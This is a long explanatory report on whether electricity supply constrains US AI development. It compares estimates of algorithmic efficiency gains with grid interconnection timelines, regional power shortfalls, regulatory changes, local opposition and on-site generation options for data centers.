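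Horton (2026), who worked on energy policy for the British government for eight years, also raises an objection about timing in *AI is going to run out of power*. If U.S. AI data centers grow tenfold from 2025 to 2030, to 50 GW, and tenfold again by 2035, they will need 500 GW, more than all American customers use today. Horton thinks companies would have to invest much more in energy infrastructure now to keep growing into the 2030s. Horton and Ostrovsky could both be right, since Ostrovsky's optimism is mainly about this decade. The second tenfold increase would also cost over $20 trillion at Foxconn's price per gigawatt, so a lack of money might well stop it before a lack of power did.

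Public opposition is harder to answer with money. In *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, a former member of Congress argues that Americans may refuse to spend a trillion dollars or more on the grid, or to accept nuclear plants near their homes, for a technology they expect to take their jobs. Companies can offer to pay for the grid upgrades, which would address the complaint about cost, but money cannot easily relieve people's fear of losing their jobs. The fastest sources of power can also create new opposition. Ostrovsky cites an analysis showing that nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen respiratory disease, spiked in Memphis neighborhoods after xAI installed its turbines nearby. Where voters or regulators refuse a project outright, companies cannot build it there at any price, so this objection also challenges the logic of the argument that power can be bought. Whether opposition limits AI as a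 whole depends on how many other places would still accept these projects.

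## The case that better algorithms matter more than power

AI improves through better methods and data as well as more compute, because they reduce the compute, and so the electricity, that a given result requires. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as the company's much older GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. People who think algorithms matter more than power conclude that methods and data determine how fast AI improves, and that a company with no more electricity than last year can build a much better model.

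*From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares the efficiency gain from better algorithms to having more chips. Researchers call actual compute multiplied by this gain "effective compute".

### How researchers measure it

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate it as the improvement that growth in compute does not explain (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). For each model, they need a release date, an estimate of training compute and a measure of performance.

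One method fits a formula to many models at once. A simple version is:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, researchers compare models of different sizes that one company trained with the same methods and data. They can then calculate b for every other model and measure how fast b rises. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

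*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used this formula after combining 38 tests into a single capability scale for 179 models. It estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The estimate of k is weak because it is based on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. One generation of Llama implies a fourfold annual fall and another implies a twentyfold fall.

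In a second method, researchers choose a test score, find the model that reached it with the least compute so far, and track how quickly later models beat that record. This method needs no formula for capability and is easier to follow, but a single bad estimate of a model's compute can determine the whole trend.

### The threefold baseline

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues provided the usual baseline in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with separate trends for how efficiently models use their size and their data. They measured performance by how well each model predicted the next piece of text in standard collections, such as Wikipedia articles.

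The compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year that is usually rounded to threefold. The 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to yearly falls of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The exact formula made little difference to the central estimate, as the ten best of about 90 versions gave a median halving time of 7.8 months. A good part of the gain came from the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models. It was worth about a sevenfold increase in compute, or nearly two years of average progress.

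Suppose a training run draws 100 MW for 90 days, using 216,000 MWh. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of three each year, the result would take a ninth of the compute two years later. On the same hardware, that would use 24,000 MWh, which is 100 MW for 10 days or about 11 MW for 90 days.

This estimate assumes that energy use is proportional to compute, that the new run keeps the chips equally busy, and that the average rate applies to this result. It also leaves out the electricity that researchers used to find the better methods. If hardware efficiency also improved by 33% a year, one of the rates that EPRI and Epoch AI assumed, the 90-day run would need about 6 MW.

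### Newer estimates

The threefold figure covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length before answering. Epoch AI credits the first reasoning models with an efficiency gain of about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests.

Not all estimates that include some post-training gains are higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts the rate at about 3.5-fold a year, based on the length of the software tasks models can complete.

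Efficiency in running finished models has improved at a similar rate. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on science, mathematics and programming tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the amount of text each model processed and produced by the lowest available price. For the best-value models, the price of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

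Some of that fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so sellers have little room to charge more than the computing costs. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining improvement was about threefold a year. The saving in electricity may be smaller. They cite energy measurements showing a 3.1-fold gain, after controlling for hardware, over the whole period from 2023 to 2025.

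*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled the price study's result with three estimates of training efficiency and found an improvement of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5- to 7.5-fold. One of the four estimates, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), is only about 9% a year because it excludes gains that depend on the size of the training run.

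Epoch AI's latest full account, a February 2026 newsletter essay by Anson Ho, gives a higher figure. Ho, who co-wrote both the 2024 baseline and the 2025 benchmark study, puts his best guess for all training, including post-training, at tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. He says his guess could change from one day to the next.

The studies Ho reviewed give ranges for algorithmic progress that run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Progress is hard to measure because companies often keep training compute secret and few tests stay difficult long enough to track models over many years. Ho's 2024 formula also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. If laboratories with better methods also tend to use more compute, the formula credits compute with some of the gains from methods. If they tend to use less, it understates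 the effect of compute. By one calculation, correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower than Ho's.

### Catching up with an existing model

The highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper by Aaron Scher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI. Scher applied the second method to models released from 2023 to 2025, using scores from an index that averages ten tests. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median score level, and nearly 60-fold a year in an average that gave more weight to the levels with better data.

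Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how fast this can happen. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model writes much more text to reach an answer and costs more to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

The rates vary between score levels, from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. One of the steepest lines starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute. The line is steep because Grok 3 used a lot of compute for its score, not because algorithms improved that much in a week. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another suspect model. The weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, so these two models do not explain the result. Scher's best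 guess is 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2- to 200-fold.

The table applies each training estimate to the 100 MW example.

| Estimate | Annual fall in compute | Range | Power for the same result two years later, over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | about 3-fold | 1.8- to 6.3-fold | 11 MW |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2- to 40-fold | 8 MW |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | 1- to 50-fold | 2.8 MW |
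| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold | 1 MW |
| Scher | 16- to 60-fold | 2- to 200-fold | 0.03 to 0.4 MW |

If efficiency improved 60-fold a year, a training run that needed 100 MW would need about as much power as three H100 servers after two years. Few people would expect so large a drop for an arbitrary result, which is a good reason not to compound the fastest catch-up rate over several years.

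Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier, the best capability anyone has reached. A company catching up can use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. A company at the frontier has no better model to learn from. Followers also know that the result is possible, and may know roughly how the leader achieved it.

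The tests probably also inflate the catch-up rate. Developers may tune newer models to well-known tests, and reasoning models can replace some training compute with compute used for each answer. These effects make the 16- to 60-fold figure a poor estimate of how much the best models would gain from better methods.

However, distillation may explain less of the gap than it first appears to. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models they believed were distilled, but got similar results when they included them. It is also hard to tell from public information which models were distilled.

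The catch-up rate still matters to companies and countries that are short of power or chips. It helps explain how Chinese developers have stayed close to U.S. ones with much less compute. But they can catch up this quickly only after someone else has trained the leading model.

### Better algorithms or better data

Most of these estimates count better data as algorithmic progress because they cannot separate the two. Ho prefers the term "software progress" and thinks data may account for most of it. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two designs are too similar for that to be plausible. Developers have meanwhile replaced much of their raw web text with filtered or specially written material, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars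 on data.

Experiments with fixed training budgets show how much the choice of data can matter. In Nvidia experiments reported in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models of the same size trained on the same amount of text averaged 60.1 on ten tests with the best of three datasets and 53.2 with the worst. The gap of about 7 points was larger than the gain from the model design change the paper was testing. One likely reason is that the best dataset contains rewritten versions of the same facts. In earlier experiments, a model often could not use a fact after seeing it 100 times in identical words, but could once the training text expressed it in varied ways.

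*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the algorithms themselves have improved slowly. It estimates that changes to the core learning method, excluding the Transformer and the correct settings for training it, have brought a gain of perhaps tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Its example is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat cost $73, down roughly 600-fold from about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The essay suggests that this fall combines factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning methods and 2.5 from better use of the hardware.

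These factors are guesses by a writer who has never trained a language model, but their total is still useful. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or a little less than twofold a year, which is below all the central estimates in the table.

An electricity saving counts the same whether it comes from an algorithm or from data, as long as the saving is real. Text written by human experts takes little power to produce, but generating text with another AI model can take a lot, and estimates that count only the final training run leave out that power.

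### Progress with power held fixed

The strong version of the case for algorithms is that AI would keep improving substantially even if its power supply stopped growing. Ho, Denain and colleagues provide the best numbers for testing this. On their scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute had been held fixed, better methods and data would have added about 0.3 units a year.

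Compute would grow even if power stayed fixed, because new chips do more work per watt. If hardware efficiency improved by 33% a year, the formula would add 0.168 × ln(1.33), or 0.05 units, bringing the total to 0.35, nearly two-thirds of the actual rate. This estimate is very uncertain, because methods and data alone could contribute anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units.

Capability on this scale closely tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. At 0.3 units a year, that length would roughly triple annually, compared with a 7.6-fold increase at the actual rate. Tripling each year would still be fast by the standards of most technologies.

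GPT-5 is evidence for the claim. OpenAI used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and still gained about a year's worth of capability. It did so by putting more effort into post-training a smaller model. However, some of the improvement came from letting the model reason for longer, which takes more compute each time someone uses it.

In their price study, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, improved about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held fixed. The cost of running the leading models actually rose 3- to 18-fold a year, so developers have been using efficiency gains to do more rather than to save power.

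Better methods have probably contributed more than additional electricity has. Methods have improved roughly threefold a year, while the power of the leading training runs has grown only about 2.2-fold a year since 2018, although the two trends cover different periods. An older result by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues seems to contradict the strong claim, because it attributed 60 to 95% of the performance gains in their data to larger models and datasets, and only 5 to 40% to algorithms. But much of the extra compute came from more efficient chips and longer training runs rather than from more power. None of this shows whether power or better methods were scarcer, because a shortage of power could be the reason that power contributed less.

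The main objection is that researchers need compute to discover better methods. Whitfill and colleagues model algorithmic progress as depending only on the compute available for experiments. In their model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and if compute stopped growing, growth in task length would slow toward zero. They acknowledge that their assumption is open to dispute because it leaves out any contribution from additional researchers, human or AI.

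Tadepalli makes nearly the opposite assumption, leaving out the compute needed for experiments, which is the only research input in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. In Tadepalli's model, AI systems do a growing share of AI research on a fixed stock of chips, and progress becomes self-accelerating in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli does not treat this figure as a probability. How fast AI would improve with power held fixed depends largely on whether better researchers can learn more from the same number of experiments.

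## How long the grid takes to supply a new data center

More experiments need more chips, which usually go into a new data center with a new grid connection. If the connection takes longer than the building, finished halls sit empty until power arrives. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, reports that companies typically ask for power within two years. A gigawatt-scale site takes up to two years to build, so a grid that met those requests would not delay its opening. Utilities come close to meeting them in some parts of the country and are about five years late in others.

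### The steps of a connection

A developer first applies to the local utility, giving the site, the power it wants and the date it wants it. Engineers then simulate the grid with the new load at the worst hours of the year, and with a major line or plant out of service, to see what would overload. They list the upgrades needed, and the developer and the utility agree on who pays. Next, the utility orders transformers and circuit breakers and builds or enlarges a substation. If existing lines or plants can't serve the load, someone also has to build new ones.

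These steps have no standard timetable. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, objected that PJM's rulebook lacks provisions on how large loads apply to connect, how engineers study them and how they must operate once connected (*Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act*, 2026). PJM has since proposed to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

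Getting equipment takes longer than the studies. In 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president, put the wait for a large transformer at 80 to 210 weeks. The IEA estimates that building a new transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight years. A gas turbine takes about four and a half years to arrive, according to a Financial Times analysis covered in The Decoder's *Aging power grid puts OpenAI and Microsoft's growth at risk*.

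| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Application and studies, as PJM proposes | 1 year |
| Large transformer, from order to delivery | 1.5 to 4 years |
| New transmission line | 4 to 8 years |
| Gas turbine, from order to delivery | about 4.5 years |
| New power plant, from grid request to operation | 5 years (median) |
| Gigawatt-scale data center, construction | up to 2 years |

If studies take a year and the utility orders transformers only afterwards, a site that doesn't need a new line would get power two and a half to five years after applying. Song and colleagues list two and a half years for Dallas, which matches the low end. A site that needs a new line would wait five to nine years, and their figure for Virginia is seven. Ordering transformers early can shorten the wait for a site that doesn't need a new line, but does little for one that does.

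Berkeley Lab's five-year median for power plants covers projects that began operating in 2025. Press reports often present such figures as a data center's wait for power. The Decoder, for example, gives a national average of more than eight years "from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation". That phrase is normally used for power plants, and the figure is hard to reconcile with Berkeley Lab's median. A data center has to wait for a new plant only if its region has no spare generation.

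Kathryn Burke, who works on energy for the insurance firm Marsh, told Osmonbekov that 50 to 60% of data center projects will miss the one-to-two-year timelines their developers hope for. Insurers profit from worry about delays, but independent figures suggest her forecast is mild. According to BloombergNEF, even the four largest cloud companies take an average of 5.3 years from the start of planning to opening, although that includes time spent on land, permits and construction.

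### Plants, lines, transformers and turbines

For most of the year, the U.S. has more power plants than it needs. Its coal plants and its more efficient gas plants ran at only 50 to 55% of capacity over the past decade, according to Levitt and Giuffre. But supply has to match demand at every moment, and in the hours when supply is tightest, the spare capacity shrinks to about 70 GW, slightly more than California's peak demand. A data center that runs around the clock adds to demand in those hours too.

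Dependable capacity is growing slowly. According to Utility Dive, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that fossil-fuel capacity fell by 21 GW from 2024 to 2025, while the capacity that batteries, wind and solar can provide at peak rose by 23 GW. The net gain was 2 GW, while Berkeley Lab's estimates imply that U.S. data centers added about 5 GW of average load in 2025. NERC blames delays in connecting new plants and unexpected retirements, and notes that capacity also fell short of projections the year before.

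Like Gillett, S&P Global (2026) calls grid connectivity, rather than generating capacity, the primary constraint on data centers. Levitt and Giuffre write that the problem grows with the size of the campus, because a load of several hundred megawatts at one point strains the local network, and fixing that can require large transformers and breakers that are hard to get.

Many American transformers date from the 1960s and 1970s, so data centers are competing for new ones with utilities that need replacements. The Decoder reports that lead times for large transformers are three to four times as long as in 2020, but the IEA found in 2025 that lead times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. Both can be true if waits had already lengthened before the IEA's three-year period began.

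Gas turbines have the longest wait of any equipment discussed here, at four and a half years. Orders for large turbines reached 14 GW in 2024, a 20-year high, and orders for U.S. projects totaled another 18 GW in the first half of 2025. If the wait stays the same, a utility that orders a turbine today would receive it in mid-2031. Nearly all the turbines that will run in 2028 are therefore already on order.

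Levitt and Giuffre expect 55 to 65 GW of new gas capacity on the grid from 2025 to 2030, about twice what they expected before the data center boom, but most of it will arrive too late for 2028. Until then, old plants provide much of the relief. Since the start of 2023, owners have postponed closing more than 37 GW of coal capacity or planned to convert it to gas. Restarting and upgrading nuclear plants should add around 3 GW by 2030.

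### Supply against demand through 2028

The most quoted estimate of the shortfall comes from the Financial Times. As The Decoder reports it, new data centers will need 44 GW of additional power by 2028, but grid bottlenecks will limit new supply to about 25 GW, leaving a 19 GW gap. The demand figure is close to S&P Global's 2025 forecast that grid power for data centers and crypto mines will rise by 46 GW between 2025 and 2028.

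In S&P's own comparison, which runs to 2030, Levitt and Giuffre set the 70 GW of spare capacity against about 85 GW of expected data center requests, an apparent deficit of 15 GW. But serving 85 GW reliably takes about 100 GW of plants, because some will be out of service at any time, so the real deficit is nearer 30 GW. Much of the spare capacity is also in the wrong regions. They expect the shortage to be worst through 2028 and 2029.

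Two banks project larger gaps. Morgan Stanley projects a shortfall of 32 GW by 2028, about 34% of what developers need, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028*. Liu gave the bank's figure as 33 GW. Bank of America expects data center demand to exceed utilities' planned additions by more than 100 GW through 2030, according to Wilden (2026) in *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*.

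| Estimate | Year | Power needed | Gap | Supply counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, via The Decoder | 2028 | 44 GW | 19 GW | New supply |
| Morgan Stanley, via EconoTimes | 2028 | about 94 GW | 32 GW | Includes possible on-site power |
| Levitt and Giuffre | 2030 | 85 GW, or 100 GW with reserves | 15 to 30 GW | Spare plants at the tightest hours |
| Bank of America, via Wilden | 2030 | none given | over 100 GW | Utilities' planned additions |

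Bank of America's gap is the largest partly because planned additions don't include existing spare capacity. Arshad reports an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that, to stay at 5% of grid capacity through 2030, data centers would have to get up to 58% of their power, about 110 GW, from outside the grid. That implies total demand of about 190 GW, well above the 148 GW of interconnection capacity in Berkeley Lab's reference case. Howden considers this outcome unlikely.

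All these gaps depend on how much of the requested power data centers will draw. The Financial Times estimate has a gap between 25 GW and 44 GW, which remains if the 44 GW is already an estimate of peak load. If the 44 GW is instead the size of grid connections, the gap disappears when new sites peak at 57% of that (25 GW) or less. Older Texas sites peaked at 40 to 50% of their connections, but AI campuses may run much closer to the limit.

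NERC's latest long-term assessment, from January 2026, forecasts that summer peak demand will grow by 224 GW, or 24%, over ten years, mostly because of new data centers. The growth it had forecast a year earlier was about 40% lower. NERC builds its totals from utilities' forecasts, so they probably include some of the inflated requests in those forecasts. NERC found a high risk of shortages within five years in PJM, most of Texas, parts of the Pacific Northwest, and the Midwestern grid run by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO).

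The evidence suggests that a shortage of generation explains few of the delays developers have met so far, but could explain many more by the end of the decade. PJM's reserve margin is not projected to fall below NERC's reference level until 2029. The outlook for Texas has improved for 2026 and 2027, with problems expected later. NERC saw no high-risk regions for the summer of 2026, though *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) quotes analysts who regard this as a reprieve.

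Rob Gramlich of Grid Strategies told Osmonbekov that utilities generally do not connect customers they cannot serve reliably. A 19 GW gap would therefore mostly lead to longer waits, or to connections that the utility can interrupt when the grid is near its limit, rather than to blackouts.

### PJM and Texas

PJM covers all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, and the District of Columbia. It forecasts that its peak load will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that coming from data centers. Some of its utilities expect much faster growth. AES Ohio, for example, forecasts more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak.

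Groups that promote new grid technology told FERC that PJM could host as much as 70% of future U.S. data center development. That looks too high, since PJM's 30 GW is about 36% of the national growth that S&P Global forecast in 2025 for the same six years.

Even so, it will be hard to build new plants fast enough. BloombergNEF expects PJM to have 31 GW of data centers by 2030 and 28.7 GW of new generation, according to ITPro's *US data center power demand forecast to hit 106GW by 2035*. If all the new plants burned gas, PJM's ratings would allow only about 22 GW to count toward meeting peak demand, and solar would count for far less. When PJM reopened its queue for new plants, it received applications from 811 projects totaling 220 GW, according to ENR's *Grid Operator PJM Interconnection Aims Changes to Speed New Capacity Adds*. But many proposed plants never open, and PJM's proposed fast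 track would take only ten projects a year, according to Troutman Energy Report's *PJM Proposes Expedited Generator Interconnection Track* (2026).

Pennsylvania's utility regulator commissioned a study of what would happen if data centers kept growing. DiGangi (2026) reports in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* that, in the worst case, PJM would run short of power on more than 13 days a year by 2030. That is over 100 times as many as grid planners aim for, which is one day in ten years. The study illustrates the risk of connecting everyone on request, which Gramlich says utilities avoid doing.

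PJM tries to attract power plants with capacity auctions, in which plant owners commit to have power available in a future year. For the year that began in June 2024, the price in most of PJM was about $29 per megawatt per day. For the year beginning in June 2027, it is $333, the auction's price cap, and PJM still bought about 6.6 GW less than its reliability target.

At $333, a data center with a peak load of 1 GW pays about $122 million a year for capacity, or 1.5% of the site's roughly $8 billion annual cost. AI companies could pay several times as much, but the cap prevents them from bidding the price up. This weakens the argument that money will bring new supply. Wood Mackenzie, a research firm, found that prices in competitive power markets were still too low to attract new plants. Raising the cap would raise bills for everyone, because these markets can't confine the higher price to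 large customers.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state, has no capacity auction. Power plants there earn money by selling energy and reserves, so prices rise very high for a few hours when power is scarce. ERCOT also connects new plants faster, because it mainly studies the local network and cuts a plant's output later if lines elsewhere are full.

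Faster connections have not solved the supply problem. The consultancy Ascend Analytics predicts that more than 80% of the new large loads seeking a connection in ERCOT will have no matching generation by 2030, according to *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026). Many of those loads will never be built, so the percentage is a poor measure of real shortages. BloombergNEF offers a more useful forecast that reserve margins in ERCOT could become risky after 2028, which fits NERC's timing. According to Levitt and Giuffre, state programs to speed up gas plants will have limited effect until 2029.

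ERCOT has also started to study large loads in groups, beginning with a round called Batch Zero. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) found no evidence yet that this change has helped.

Long waits have not stopped growth even in Virginia. S&P Global forecast in May that data centers there would draw 16.6 GW from the grid in 2026, up 27.7% in a year, and that demand in Ohio and Iowa would grow by more than half. Many of these sites must have applied years ago, so long waits affect them less than they affect newer projects.

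### The Virginia incident and the new rules

On July 10, 2024, a surge arrester failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia. Automatic equipment tried repeatedly to restore the line, and each attempt made the voltage dip for a fraction of a second. The grid kept operating, but protection systems at about 60 data centers counted the dips and switched the sites to backup power, which took about 1,500 MW of load off the grid almost at once.

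Operators routinely plan for a large power plant to fail, but here supply suddenly exceeded demand, which pushed up voltage and frequency. They kept control, but a bigger loss of load could damage equipment or make power plants shut down. The campus Microsoft is building in Wisconsin could alone drop more load than all 60 sites did. NERC has issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, which requires companies to act on such losses, according to Utility Dive's *Reliability*.

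Stricter rules can delay a connection, because engineers have to study how a site behaves during a grid disturbance as well as how much power it draws. But the federal government mainly wanted faster connections. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy asked FERC to consider standard national procedures for connecting large loads. FERC instead issued separate orders in June 2026 to the six regional grid operators it regulates, asking each to defend its rules or propose better ones, according to White & Case. ERCOT was not included because its grid is almost entirely outside FERC's authority.

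In its order to PJM, FERC suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak of at least 50 MW, connected above 69 kilovolts and not sharing a connection with a power plant. FERC wants clearer procedures for these customers, more openness about the cost of upgrades, agreements that keep those costs off other customers' bills, and special service for loads that can cut their use. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, describe the operators as on a "short leash". Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, reports Commissioner David LaCerte's remark that FERC will write the solutions itself if the operators fail to act.

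PJM (2026) argued in July that its first large plan would let it connect every large load by making those that brought too little new supply the first to lose power in a shortage. On October 9, FERC rejected most of the plan, including its rules for customers who bring their own new capacity. FERC found that the proposed power cuts intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

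The major grid operators filed new proposals on November 16 that have not yet taken effect. PJM's one-year study would help developers who now wait longer than a year for an answer, but it wouldn't speed up transformer deliveries. FERC also wants any new rules to leave existing agreements largely unchanged, so most sites due to open by 2028 will see little benefit.

States control retail service, and many have acted faster than FERC. S&P Global reports that Oregon's 2025 law puts customers of 20 MW or more in a separate class with contracts of at least ten years. A Texas law from the same year requires customers with new loads of 75 MW or more to pay for studies, disclose duplicate requests and accept power cuts in a grid emergency. Some states, including Delaware, now require data centers to supply their own power.

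BloombergNEF reviewed connection policies in 17 markets and concluded that most are too new to judge. Rules that make developers put money at risk have the best record. In Ohio, such a rule cut requests from more than 30 GW to 13 GW by BloombergNEF's count, though others have reported a fall to 5.64 GW. A shorter queue is only indirect evidence of faster connections. Engineers spend less time studying projects that nobody will build, but serious projects still need the same substations and lines.

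### Local opposition

On November 3, 2026, voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so national surveys are better evidence of general opinion. In one conducted that summer by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centers in their area.

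Developers tend to describe the objection more narrowly. Charley Daitch, who runs the developer Rowan Digital Infrastructure, told S&P Global that communities mostly oppose transmission lines "running through their backyards" rather than data centers. The survey results contradict this, though he is probably right that a site needing no new line meets less resistance. The lines that take longest to build are also the most likely to draw opponents from outside the data center's town.

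Higher electricity bills are a major complaint about data centers, and independent evidence supports it. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that, across four grids, data centers paid only $3.12 billion (38%) of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs linked to their growth in 2025. They also found that data centers raised wholesale prices by nearly 20% in California's southern Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth, Arshad reports. Household bills rose by less because wholesale power makes up only 30 to 50% of a bill.

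Lawsuits, moratoriums and local resistance blocked or delayed at least $156 billion of projects in 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs. That represents roughly 3.5 GW if the sum includes chips, at about $44 billion per gigawatt, or about 11 GW if it covers only buildings and electrical equipment, at about $14 billion per gigawatt. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the 48 GW that developers had under construction or committed early in 2025, and some of the affected projects were only delayed.

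The November votes will mostly affect sites where construction has not started, few of which could have opened by 2028. The votes matter more for later years, when companies will need new land, new power lines and the consent of many more towns. In April, governors of both parties in PJM's region pressed the grid operator to shield households from the cost of data centers.

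## Whether data centers can avoid waiting for the grid

Developers who cannot get a grid connection in time can build their own power plants, agree to use less power when supply is tight, or spread their computing over sites that already have power. On-site gas plants have helped the most so far, with about 5 GW running by November 2026. Using less power when supply is tight could in theory help far more, but trials have tested it only on small clusters.

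### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

An on-site plant saves time because it needs no new transmission line, only generating equipment, a gas supply and an air permit. Utilities usually buy heavy-duty gas turbines, which use fuel efficiently but have the longest queue. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) puts lead times for new gas turbines at five to seven years, longer than the four and a half years in the Financial Times analysis.

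Data center developers mostly avoid that queue by buying smaller generating equipment. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a June 2026 study by the data firm Cleanview, reviewed 59 data centers that planned to generate their own power. Only one planned to use heavy-duty turbines. The others chose equipment that often burns more gas per unit of electricity but arrives sooner.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Time needed |
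|---|---|---|
| Turbine on a trailer | 35 MW | 14 days to install, according to its maker |
| Turbine derived from a jet engine | 36 MW | 13 months from order to completion at Abilene |
| Gas engine | about 2 MW | 8 to 19 months from order to planned delivery, for 2 GW in West Virginia |
| Fuel cells | Modular | About 7 months from contract to planned start, for a 328 MW project |
| Heavy-duty turbine | up to about 400 MW | 1 to 2 years to install, after a wait of several years |

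Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines. Manufacturing capacity limits their supply. Bloom Energy makes about 1 GW of them a year and plans to reach 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. At that rate it could make 4 GW in 2027 and 2028 combined, but its deals with Oracle, the cloud company Nebius and a project in Wyoming already total up to 4 GW.

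Smaller turbines are also in short supply. Crusoe, which is developing the Abilene campus, told the aircraft company Boom Supersonic that it had bought all the turbines it could get and still had GPUs it couldn't power. Crusoe then ordered 29 turbines from Boom, which had never sold power equipment, for delivery from 2027.

Those turbines cost $1.25 billion for 1.21 GW, or about $1 billion per gigawatt. Fuel cells cost more. A utility agreed to pay $2.65 billion for a batch that Thomas thinks is for the Wyoming project. If the batch is the full 900 MW, that would be about $2.9 billion per gigawatt. Neither price includes fuel, pipelines or spare machines, and building a plant generally costs more than connecting to the grid, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

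Still, the generators add only a few percent to the cost of an AI data center, which is about $44 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. Microsoft's contract with Nebius for a New Jersey site is worth $11.6 billion per gigawatt each year. That is less than a third of the revenue Huang's estimate implies, but it would cover the cost of Boom's turbines in about five weeks.

### Surveys and counts of on-site plants

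Bloom Energy surveyed 156 data center decision-makers for its June 2026 update. If the grid were the bottleneck, 61% of developers said they would make on-site power their main strategy, and 12% said they would move to a site with power. Respondents expected about a third of U.S. data centers to use only on-site power by 2030.

That last forecast is not believable if it means a third of all sites. The country had about 2,800 data centers in 2025, so a third would be more than 900, but developers have announced only a little over 100 on-site gas plants. The respondents may have been thinking of new capacity. Bloom also sells the equipment the respondents expect to buy.

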